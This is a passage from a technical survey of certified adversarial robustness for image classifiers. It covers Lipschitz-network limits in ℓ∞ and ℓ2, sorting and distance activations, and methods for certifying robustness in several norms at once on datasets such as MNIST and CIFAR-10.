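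A standard Lipschitz network falls far short of this:

1. Moving from the origin to eᵢ changes a first-layer neuron by at most |wᵢ|. Over all d moves, its changes add up to at most |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which is at most 1.
2. A neuron in the next layer combines first-layer neurons with weights whose absolute values total at most 1, so its changes over the d moves also add up to at most 1. The same holds in every later layer, however wide or deep the network is.
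3. The changes in the two class scores therefore add up to at most 2 over the d moves, and for at least one i they add up to at most 2/d.
4. If the network classifies both the origin and this eᵢ with margin m, the difference between the scores must change by 2m. So m is at most 1/d, and the certified radius m/2 is at most 1/(2d).

With 3,072 inputs the limit is 0.00016, or 0.04/255, whereas 0.5 is attainable. A linear network that gives every input a weight of 1/d reaches the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that every non-constant function of the number of ones in the input has a dataset with the same limit. These functions include AND, majority and parity (whether the number of ones is odd). For some of them the dataset in the proof grows exponentially with d, but d + 1 points are always enough to keep the radius at or below 1/d.

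The difficulty comes from having to separate the origin from every eᵢ, not from distance alone. A neuron could separate the origin from e₁ perfectly by giving all its weight to the first input, but it would then ignore the inputs in which the other eᵢ differ from the origin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why standard networks do badly even on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. The theorem doesn't imply a limit for MNIST, because two different digits usually differ in many pixels.

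The theorem limits the certified radius but not the classifier's actual robustness. An ordinary ReLU network can compute max(x) exactly by repeatedly applying max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Scaling down its weights and biases to meet the row limits shrinks the scores but leaves every decision unchanged. The true radius is still 1/2, but the margin now certifies a radius of at most 1/(2d). Zhang and colleagues note that bounding the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, instead of multiplying layer constants, would probably avoid the limit, but certification would take more computation.

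### Why ℓ2 has no such obstacle

An ℓ2-Lipschitz network with absolute-value activations can compute max(x) for any number of inputs without any scaling down. Start with two values a and b and the orthogonal matrix H = (1/√2) · [1, 1; 1, −1] from the earlier two-layer example. Multiplying by H gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the second and multiplying by H again gives

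((a + b) + |a − b|)/2 = max(a, b) and ((a + b) − |a − b|)/2 = min(a, b).

(Adding a large constant to the first value beforehand, and correcting for it later, prevents an absolute value there from having an effect.) Repeating the step on pairs of values gives the maximum of all d inputs. On the OR dataset, suitably scaled scores certify an ℓ2 radius of 1/2 for any d.

Each row of H has an absolute sum of √2, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 1. The resulting pair (max, min) is 1-Lipschitz in both norms, but element-wise activations can produce it only with a matrix that stretches ℓ∞ distances. Dividing both copies of H by √2 would satisfy this limit but halve the output, and each further round of comparisons would halve it again.

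The maximum and minimum are order statistics, functions that return the k-th largest value for some k. Zhang and colleagues prove that any standard Lipschitz network for ℓ∞ differs from any order statistic of d values by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input with values between 0 and 1. The largest error is therefore at least 1/4 for two values and at least 0.4998 for 3,072, barely better than the largest error of 1/2 from always outputting 1/2. The error is also at least 1/20 throughout some cube with sides of at least 1/10. In thousands of dimensions, such a cube occupies a negligible share of the input space, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the error is on typical inputs.

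### How sorting and distance neurons escape

Anil and colleagues replaced the element-wise activation with GroupSort, which divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and is the same operation as the MinMax activation used in many ℓ2-Lipschitz networks. Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves every ℓp norm.

Sorting also relaxes the limit behind the OR result. The output max(a, b) can follow a in some of the d moves and b in others, so its changes can add up to 2 even if those of a and b each add up to 1. Each MaxMin layer can at most double the total. In a network with M affine layers and MaxMin between them, the total for each score is at most 2^(M−1), and the certified radius on the OR dataset is at most 2^(M−2)/d. With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, this gives:

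| Network | Upper limit on the certified ℓ∞ radius for OR |
|---|---|
| Standard Lipschitz network, any depth | 0.0006 |
| MaxMin, 4 layers | 0.005 |
| MaxMin, 10 layers | 0.33 |
| MaxMin, 11 layers | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞-distance net, 2 layers | 0.5 |

The last two networks reach their limits. Ten rounds of pairwise comparison reduce 784 values to one maximum, and an eleventh affine layer turns this maximum into two scores. More generally, Zhang and colleagues show that a depth of order log d is necessary and sufficient for a MaxMin network to compute an order statistic.

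Some Boolean functions need much deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a MaxMin network computes a Boolean function, another network of the same shape computes it with at most one non-zero weight per neuron, equal to 1 or −1. These weights only select values and flip signs, much as a signed permutation does, so the network reduces to a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with one output and M layers has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, but Claude Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d. The depth needed for these functions must therefore grow in proportion to d.

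An ℓ∞-distance neuron finds the largest difference from its stored values over all its inputs at once. To compute an OR, set the bias to −1 and choose the stored values as follows:

- −1 for an input that should count when it is 1;
- 2 for an input that should count when it is 0;
- 1/2 for an input that the neuron should ignore.

An input that counts is then at distance 2 from its stored value, and one that doesn't is at distance 1 or less. After adding the bias, the neuron outputs 1 if any input counts and 0 otherwise.

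Two layers can compute every Boolean function, because each one is an OR of ANDs, and an AND is the negation of an OR. For example, exclusive or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One hidden neuron stores (2, −1) and outputs 0 only for the input (1, 0), and another stores (−1, 2) and outputs 0 only for (0, 1). The output neuron stores (2, 2), so it outputs 1 when either hidden neuron outputs 0.

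A similar construction gives all the order statistics, but the hidden layer can be very large. For the median of d values, it needs as many neurons as there are ways to choose half of the inputs, which grows exponentially with d. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding layers reduces the size to a polynomial in d.

### Only the first layer has to match the norm

Anil and colleagues also show that most of a network can stay the same when the norm of the certificate changes. They measure the input perturbation in ℓp, but measure every change inside the network by its largest coordinate. Only the first weight matrix then depends on p. By Hölder's inequality, a first-layer neuron with weights w moves by at most ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, so the limits are:

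| Norm of the certificate | Limit on each row of the first layer | Limit on each row of later layers |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest absolute weight at most 1 | Absolute sum at most 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length at most 1 | Absolute sum at most 1 |
| ℓ∞ | Absolute sum at most 1 | Absolute sum at most 1 |

A first-layer row proportional to (0.6, 0.8) would be scaled to (0.75, 1) for an ℓ1 certificate, (0.6, 0.8) for ℓ2 and about (0.43, 0.57) for ℓ∞. In each case, no class score changes by more than the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm, so a margin of M certifies a radius of M/2 in that norm.

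A finished network with margin M has certified radii of M/(2A₁) in ℓ∞ and M/(2A₂) in ℓ2, where A₁ and A₂ are the largest ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of any first-layer row. Suppose each row has 3,072 Gaussian-like weights and A₁ = 1. Then A₂ is about 1/44, and a margin of 0.1 gives a certified radius of 0.05 in ℓ∞ and about 2.2 in ℓ2. Rescaling the first layer and all the biases to make A₂ equal to 1 would leave both radii unchanged.

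Dividing each row by its ℓ2 norm instead of its ℓ1 norm changes the function, because dense rows grow more than sparse ones. Under the ℓ2 limit, a row that spreads its weight evenly over the whole image can have the same Euclidean length as one that uses a single pixel. Under the ℓ∞ limit, it would have to be √d times shorter. After the change, the network needs further training under the new limits.

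Anil and colleagues prove that, for every p, MaxMin networks under these limits can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓp, to any accuracy, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Such a class of networks is a universal approximator. The proof relies on two properties of the class:

- **It can match any two points.** If the target function g has values at x and y that differ by at most ‖x − y‖_p, some linear function within the first-layer limit takes exactly those values.
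- **It contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members.** Two networks can run side by side, and MaxMin then compares their outputs.

For a fixed point x and each point y, some network matches g at both x and y. The minimum of some finite set of these networks is below g + ε everywhere and equals g at x. Repeating this for suitable points x and taking the maximum of these minima gives a function within ε of g on the whole set.

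Two networks can run side by side under the row limits because those limits apply to each neuron separately, so adding neurons does not affect whether the existing ones meet them. A spectral norm limit applies to a layer's whole matrix, so combining two layers that each meet the limit can exceed it. For example, the row (1, 0) has spectral norm 1, but stacking it on a copy of itself gives a matrix with spectral norm √2.

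### Universal approximation in ℓ2

For p = 2, the theorem already provides a universal class of networks for ℓ2 certificates, but these networks limit row sums after the first layer instead of using orthogonal matrices. Anil and colleagues couldn't prove that MaxMin networks with a spectral norm limit on every layer are also universal, although they hadn't found a Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. Zhang and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2022.

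Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove universality for networks of residual layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

Each such layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), it turns (x₁, x₂) into their maximum and minimum, so a residual layer can compare values with an ordinary ReLU. This layer is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but most are not. With W = (0.6, 0.8), the layer reflects half of the plane using a matrix whose rows have absolute sums of 1.24, so it can increase ℓ∞ distances by a factor of up to 1.24.

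Murari and colleagues give two versions of the result, both for functions with a single output. In one, the width and depth can grow without limit, and the first linear map, which expands the input to the network's width, has no direct limit on its norm. The theorem requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which a designer can't guarantee one layer at a time. Published networks of this type usually limit the first map's norm to 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory doesn't show whether such networks are universal.

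The other version has explicit limits on every layer and needs a width of only d + 3, where d is the number of inputs. It keeps a copy of the input in d channels and uses the other three to calculate linear functions one at a time and compare them. The linear maps between the residual layers can increase Euclidean length. Their limits instead control the largest change among four blocks: the three single channels and the copied input. Here too, the proof does not measure all hidden values together by their Euclidean length.

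### What training finds

Universality means that a suitable network exists if the architecture is large enough. It doesn't imply that a network of practical size is adequate, or that gradient descent will find good weights.

Anil and colleagues compared activations by training ℓ2-Lipschitz networks to approximate a high-dimensional cone, where a perfect fit scores 1. With 512 inputs, ReLU networks scored 0.46 with three layers and 0.49 with seven, while MaxMin networks scored 0.72 and 0.88. FullSort, which sorts the entire layer, scored 1.00 at both depths. MaxMin and FullSort can represent the same functions if depth is unlimited, so the gap between them comes from depth and training. MaxMin did better on MNIST, misclassifying 1.25% of test images with orthonormal weights and 2.28% with ℓ∞ limits, compared with 2.06% and 4.88% for FullSort. Anil and colleagues report that FullSort is often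 harder to train.

For ℓ∞ robustness, they trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST. After every update, they projected each row back to its limit by subtracting the same amount from every absolute weight and setting the smallest weights to zero. A hinge loss penalised margins below 0.1 or 0.3 times the Lipschitz constant. These are the accuracies before and after a 200-step gradient attack:

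| Network | No attack | ℓ∞ 0.1 | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, target margin 0.1 | 93.8% | 10.3% | 0% |
| MaxMin, target margin 0.1 | 98.1% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| ReLU, target margin 0.3 | 83.1% | 29.7% | 0% |
| MaxMin, target margin 0.3 | 94.7% | 75.6% | 22.3% |
| Unconstrained, trained on attacks of size 0.1 | 99.0% | 82.1% | 0% |

Under the same limits and the same loss, MaxMin performs far better than ReLU, as expected from the results on the absolute value. These figures are upper limits on certified accuracy, and a stronger attack might lower them. The attack worked on the MaxMin network trained for the larger margin only after Anil and colleagues changed the attack's starting points.

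Zhang and colleagues list a MaxMin network with certified accuracies of 79.0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 2.0% at 0.3, compared with more than 98% and 93% for SortNet. They attribute the failure at 0.3 to shallow MaxMin networks' lack of expressive power. They also note that deeper MaxMin networks are hard to train and that earlier work used at most four layers.

The loss may also be partly responsible. Anil and colleagues state that a network is robust at radius ε if its margin exceeds Kε/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant. But two competing scores can each move by Kε, so the margin has to exceed 2Kε. A target margin of 0.3K therefore certifies a radius of only 0.15, and the loss does not push the margin up to the 0.6K that a radius of 0.3 requires. If the network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was trained with the same target, its 2.0% is weak evidence of what four MaxMin layers could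 achieve.

Expressive power alone wasn't enough for ℓ∞-distance nets to certify many images either. A two-layer net can represent every Boolean function, but the six-layer nets for CIFAR-10 certified few images until smoother neurons and a better loss improved their training.

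## Can one network hold useful certificates in several norms?

A certified radius in one norm implies a radius in every other norm, so every certified network has certificates in several norms. It is hard to make more than one large enough to be useful. On some artificial datasets no classifier can be robust in two norms at once, but measured distances between CIFAR-10 images show no such conflict at the usual radii. The best network trained by Jiang and colleagues certifies 29.3% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, with the help of an external verifier.

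### The union of several balls

A union threat model lets the attacker choose, for each image, which norm's budget to use. For three norms it is the set

Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε₁ or ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ or ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε∞}.

The union matters only if no ball contains the others, which is the nesting condition from earlier. Union certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and certifies against every perturbation in Δ. An input must be certified in every norm, so this share can't exceed the lowest single-norm certified accuracy. If a network's certified accuracy is 60% in ℓ∞ and 70% in ℓ2, its union certified accuracy can be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

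Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that running two specialised networks side by side doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one network has an ℓ2 certificate for an image and another has an ℓ∞ certificate. An ℓ2 attack may fool only the second network, and an ℓ∞ attack may fool only the first. In both cases the networks give different answers, with no indication of which is right.

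### Datasets that force a choice

Tramèr and Boneh describe a two-class dataset on which a classifier can't be robust in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. The shift η equals α/√d for some constant α, so a single weak feature carries almost no information about y, but the sum of the weak features is informative.

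With d = 3,072, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time, and no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 affects it. A classifier that uses only the sum of the weak features is right 97.7% of the time, and 97.5% after the worst ℓ1 perturbation of size 2. Each norm is therefore easy to handle on its own. But Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rates under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2η, here 0.072, and ℓ1 perturbations of size 2 average at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

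The bound follows from comparing two attacks:

1. For an input with label 1, the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now look like those of label −1, while x₀ still looks like label 1.
2. For an input with label −1, the ℓ1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀, which costs exactly 2. Now x₀ looks like label 1, while the weak features still look like label −1.
3. The two results have the same distribution but different correct labels. Whatever share of the first kind a classifier gets right, it gets the same share of the second kind wrong.
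4. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the errors average at least one half.

Changing a single value by 2 is a perturbation of size 2 in every norm, so the same steps also rule out robustness to both ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2η and ℓ2 perturbations of size 2. With α = 4, a classifier that sums the weak features would withstand just the ℓ2 perturbations on 97.7% of inputs.

The conflict depends on the radii. If the ℓ1 radius is below 1, the attacker can't change the sign of x₀, and the classifier that uses only this sign keeps its 95% accuracy in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data, and that they don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

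Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a geometric version with two concentric spheres, one for each class. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both spheres in ℓ2 is the sphere halfway between them. The ℓ∞ boundary consists of the points at equal ℓ∞ distance from both spheres, and in many places it runs close to the inner sphere. They find such a place by resting a cube on the inner sphere, at a point where a coordinate axis crosses the sphere, and enlarging the cube until its outer corners touch the outer sphere. The cube's centre is then on the ℓ∞ boundary.

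In 3,072 dimensions, with spheres of radius 1 and 2, this centre is only 0.031 from the inner sphere, whereas every point on the halfway sphere is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from both spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the ℓ2 radius of the ℓ∞ boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimal in all norms.

However, the theorem concerns only that one boundary, and in this example the halfway sphere does well in both norms. It is at least 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 from the data in ℓ∞, and no boundary can guarantee more, because the two data spheres come within 0.018 of each other in that norm. If we judge a boundary by the radius it guarantees at every point, the halfway sphere is optimal in both norms. The example shows that optimising for ℓ∞ can sacrifice ℓ2 robustness unnecessarily, but not that robustness in one norm is incompatible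 with robustness in the other.

The distances that Risse and colleagues measured between 10,000 CIFAR-10 images don't reveal a conflict either. For the radii ε₂ = 0.5 and ε∞ = 8/255, every perturbation within either radius has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The closest images from different classes are 3.61 apart, more than twice that, so a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses ℓ2 distance certifies both radii for every image in the sample.

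Adding the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 doesn't make the neighbourhoods of different classes overlap. If at most one of two perturbations from the union comes from the ℓ∞ ball, together they cover an ℓ1 distance of at most 124, which is less than the smallest ℓ1 distance between classes, 130.77. If both come from the ℓ∞ ball, they cover an ℓ∞ distance of at most 0.063, which is less than the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes, 0.27. A classifier robust to the whole union therefore exists for these images, though finding one that also works on new images is a separate problem.

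### What ℓ1 and ℓ∞ certificates imply together

Certificates in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together imply a certificate in every norm between them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculate exactly how large it is. Suppose the prediction is safe for every perturbation in the ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, and neither ball contains the other. A perturbation outside both must have at least one value above ε∞ and absolute values that sum to more than ε₁. The shortest way to reach both limits is to give one value a size of ε∞ and spread the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 values. This gives an ℓp radius of

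R_union = (ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

For an affine classifier, whose score is a weighted sum plus a constant, the guarantee is larger. Its decision boundary is flat, so the safe side is a half-space. A half-space that contains both balls also contains every point on a straight line between them. The set of all such points is the convex hull of the union, and the largest ℓp ball inside it has radius

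R_hull = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − t + t^q)^(1/q),

where t is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Unlike R_union, this doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

Most of the second formula, the one for ℓ2, follows from Hölder's inequality. Let w be the weights and M the score difference an attacker has to overcome. The ℓ1 certificate means ‖w‖∞ ≤ M/ε₁, and the ℓ∞ certificate means ‖w‖₁ ≤ M/ε∞. Since ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, the ℓ2 radius M/‖w‖₂ is at least √(ε₁ · ε∞). The terms with t add a small correction for when ε₁/ε∞ isn't a whole number.

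With the radii ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results are:

| Certificate | ℓ2 radius it implies |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball alone | 0.031 |
| ℓ1 ball alone | 0.2165 |
| Union of both balls | 0.2182 |
| Convex hull | 0.6138 |

The union adds less than 1% to what the ℓ1 certificate gives alone, while the hull nearly triples it. The follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022), gives slightly different figures. Its 0.2188 for the union is an upper bound from a simplified formula. Its 0.6178 for the hull appears to be a misprint, since the formula printed beside it gives 0.6138. The difference has no practical consequence, because both hull values exceed the common ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

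If we know only that a nonlinear network is safe in each ball, we can guarantee its safety only in their union, because its decision boundary can bend inward between the balls. For example, a classifier could change its answer for exactly the perturbations outside the union. It would satisfy both certificates and have an ℓ2 radius of 0.2182. A verifier that checks each norm separately can't rule this out.

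Two global Lipschitz certificates cover the whole convex hull of the two certified balls, even for a nonlinear network. Suppose the score gap at an input is M, and that everywhere in the input space the gap changes by at most M/r₁ per unit of ℓ1 perturbation and M/r∞ per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation. These bounds certify the radii r₁ and r∞. A perturbation inside the hull has the form λa + (1 − λ)b, where λ is between 0 and 1, ‖a‖₁ < r₁ and ‖b‖∞ < r∞. Moving by λa reduces the gap by less than λM, and then moving by (1 − λ)b reduces it by less than (1 − λ)M. The total reduction is less than M, so the prediction can't change.

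Combining the certificates this way helps little for existing designs. Each score of an ℓ∞-distance net can change by as much as a single pixel does, so the net's certified ℓ1 radius is no larger than its ℓ∞ radius. The ℓ1 ball then lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the hull of the two adds nothing. The combination is useful only if the network has a low Lipschitz constant in each norm separately.

Covering the hull is also a stronger requirement than covering the union. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who mixes a scaled-down ℓ1 perturbation with a scaled-down ℓ∞ one, which is the same as choosing from the hull. They construct a dataset on which a nonlinear classifier can resist the union but no classifier can resist the mixtures. On such data, global Lipschitz certificates for both norms at those radii can't hold on enough inputs to be useful, even though a classifier robust to the union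 exists. The gap was small in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where mixing the two attacks lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) apply the same property of linear functions to attacks that change only a few pixels. A linear function has the same largest and smallest values on a non-convex set as on its convex hull, and they use this to calculate tighter bounds inside a verifier. Their method made an existing verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, but it covers one threat model at a time.

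For ReLU networks, Croce and Hein apply the hull formula locally. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and is affine within each one. They measure the ℓ1 distance from an image to the nearest side of its region or the nearest decision boundary, whichever is closer, and do the same in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls with these radii lie on the same side of each flat boundary, so their hull fits inside the region, and R_hull computed from the two radii is a valid certificate. Their training method pushes the sides and decision boundaries away from the training images in both norms. In their 2022 paper, they acknowledge that this works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

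Attacks on larger networks suggest that the hull formula still predicts ℓ2 robustness well. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a network with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii, chosen so that √(ε₁ · ε∞) stayed at about 0.62. The ℓ2 radius implied by the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but the networks' measured ℓ2 robustness was similar in every case. They also fine-tuned a large ℓ∞-robust network for three epochs, using only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. It withstood ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 on 78.2% of images, close to the 81.7% of a network trained for ℓ2 alone. These figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits on the robustness that could be certified.

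### Training one network for three norms

CURE, the training method that Jiang and colleagues propose, aims directly at union certified accuracy. It starts from a method for ℓ∞ that finds an adversarial example for each image, places a small box around it and runs interval bound propagation on the box. For ℓ2, Jiang and colleagues find the adversarial example with an ℓ2 gradient but still propagate an ℓ∞ box, which they acknowledge makes the bounds less precise. They combine the two losses in several ways:

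- CURE-Joint adds them with fixed weights.
- CURE-Max uses whichever loss is larger.
- CURE-Random trains half of each batch on ℓ2 and half on ℓ∞.
- CURE-Scratch extends CURE-Max. It adds a penalty when the score bounds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ differ on images that the network already certifies, and keeps the part of each ordinary training update that points in the same direction as the certified one.
- CURE-Finetune applies the same penalty to a network already trained for ℓ∞, for a fifth as many epochs.

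All the networks are ordinary seven-layer convolutional networks, called CNN7. After training, an external verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks each image with linear bounds and branch and bound. The ℓ1 results come from training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ only. These are the percentages for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1:

| Training | Union | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
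| ℓ∞ only | 3.5 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 51.8 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| CURE-Max | 16.8 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 51.5 |
| CURE-Joint | 21.4 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 51.3 |
| CURE-Random | 24.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 26.3 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 49.5 |
| CURE-Finetune | 29.3 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 40.2 |

CURE-Scratch loses only 2.1 points of ℓ∞ accuracy compared with the specialised network and gains 22.1 points in ℓ2. Most of its advantage over CURE-Max comes from penalising the mismatch between bounds, which raises union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%. The change to the updates adds another 2.7 points. CURE-Finetune has the highest union accuracy but loses more than 11 points of clean accuracy compared with the ℓ∞ network it started from.

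If training for several norms did not reduce accuracy in any of them, one network could match the best specialised result in each norm, and the union accuracy could reach 36.3%. CURE-Finetune falls 7 points short of this, mostly because its accuracy in the individual norms is lower. Its union accuracy is only 0.9 points below its lowest single-norm accuracy, so the images it certifies in different norms are largely the same. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar pattern with adversarial training, at radii of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. Their best network withstood both attacks on 61.1% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with a best possible 66.2%. On most images, it withstood either both attacks or neither.

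The benefit of CURE varies greatly between datasets and radii. The last three columns give union certified accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Radii in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ only | ℓ2 only | CURE-Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3, 1, 2 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 60.3 | 5.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
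| CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255, 36/255, 72/255 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 22.4 |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, the gain over ordinary ℓ∞ training is nine images out of 1,000, and clean accuracy falls from 79.2% to 76.0%. The ℓ∞ network's union accuracy equals its ℓ∞ accuracy at these radii, so including the other two norms does not lower it. Neither ball contains the other here, so this robustness goes beyond what the norm inequality guarantees. The TinyImageNet figures are less certain because they come from only 170 images. CURE-Random scored slightly higher on that dataset, at 23.5%.

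Certified figures are particularly valuable for unions because attacks can overestimate robustness. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against all three norms, and its first layer learned thresholds that left gradient attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2 without a useful gradient. The network therefore appeared robust in those norms, but its accuracy fell to about 50% under attacks that don't use gradients. They suggested extending certified defences to several norms as one remedy.

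But CURE's certificates come from the verifier, not from the architecture. The results show that one set of weights can satisfy guarantees in three norms at radii where none implies the others. They don't show that a network could certify itself in this way, or how much accuracy it would lose under the necessary constraints. The 0.0% in ℓ∞ doesn't mean that an attack succeeded on every image, since a verifier can fail to certify an image even when the network is robust on it.

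Jiang and colleagues argue that architectures specialised for one norm don't naturally extend to several. In one comparison, their ℓ2-trained network certifies 56.6% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while a 2023 Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues certifies 52.2%. However, Jiang and colleagues don't test Lipschitz networks on the union. They also mention a 2023 method by Nandi and colleagues that certifies several norms with randomised smoothing.

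### Certificates that adapt to the norm

A few designs allow the same trained network to be certified directly in any ℓp norm. In the MaxMin networks of Anil and colleagues, for example, the ℓ∞ radius depends on A₁, the largest ℓ1 norm of any first-layer row, and the ℓ2 radius depends on A₂, the largest ℓ2 norm of any such row.

When an image must be certified at both ε∞ = 8/255 and ε₂ = 0.5, the two requirements are equally strict if A₁/A₂ ≈ 16, for example if every row has 254 nonzero weights of equal size. With denser rows, any image certified at 8/255 in ℓ∞ is also certified at 0.5 in ℓ2. This design is therefore limited by its low certified accuracy in ℓ∞, which the MNIST results showed, rather than by the addition of a second norm.

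Feature-convex networks, introduced in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), calculate a radius from the gradient at the image. They apply to two-class problems where only one class needs protection. In spam filtering, for example, attackers try to make spam pass as ordinary mail but have no reason to do the opposite. The network computes features φ(x) and a score g(φ(x)), where g is convex, and predicts the protected class when the score is positive.

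A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the tangent at φ(x) shows how fast the score can drop. By Hölder's inequality, the prediction is safe for every perturbation with

‖δ‖_p < g(φ(x)) / (L_p · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q),

where L_p is the ℓp Lipschitz constant of φ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula for a linear classifier, except that the radius is now a lower bound. Changing the norm of the certificate means changing only q and L_p, and each radius takes one forward and one backward pass.

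The formula gives no certificate for the other class, because a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent. Convexity also restricts the classifier, since the features assigned to that class must form a convex set. A dense gradient still makes the ℓ∞ radius far smaller than the ℓ2 radius. In the paper's experiments, the ℓ1 certificates matched or exceeded the best earlier methods, and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates were competitive with methods designed for a single norm. The paper also reports a gap between what feature-convex networks can represent in theory and what trained ones achieve.

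Nearest-prototype classifiers store a number of example points for each class and give an input the label of the closest one. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, show how to calculate the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly, or a lower bound on it, for several threat models. The lower bound is easy to derive when the classifier uses ℓ2 distance. The points equally far from two prototypes w and v then form a flat boundary, so the dual-norm formula applies. If w is the prototype closest to x, the ℓp distance from x to its boundary with v is

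(‖x − v‖₂² − ‖x − w‖₂²) / (2 · ‖v − w‖_q).

The smallest of these distances over all prototypes v from other classes is a certified radius.

The certificate changes with the norm, but the decision boundary remains the one for ℓ2. Suppose an image equals its prototype w, and the only rival v differs from it by 0.5 in one value and by 0.02 in the other 3,071. The certified radius is 0.61 in ℓ2, which is the best possible for this pair. In ℓ∞ it is only 0.012, although a classifier that used only the value with the large difference could reach 0.25.

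Accuracy is a further limit, because distances between raw pixel values are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Voráček and Hein report the best deterministic ℓ2 certification on MNIST at the time. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Voráček and Hein's classifier improved on an earlier prototype method by about 6 points at a radius of 1.58. For CIFAR-10, they replaced pixel distances with LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. That classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy, but its certified radius is an LPIPS distance. Converting it to a pixel radius would require a Lipschitz constant for the feature network in each norm.

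## How should the threat model be chosen before the architecture?

The layers of a certified network fix the norm of its certificate before training starts, and converting the certificate to another norm afterwards can remove most of the certified radius. The designer therefore has to decide first which input changes the network must withstand. Brau and colleagues make the more general point that robustness has no meaning until someone defines a "small" change. Each norm corresponds to a different physical limit, and some attackers are not bound by any of these limits.

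### What each norm describes

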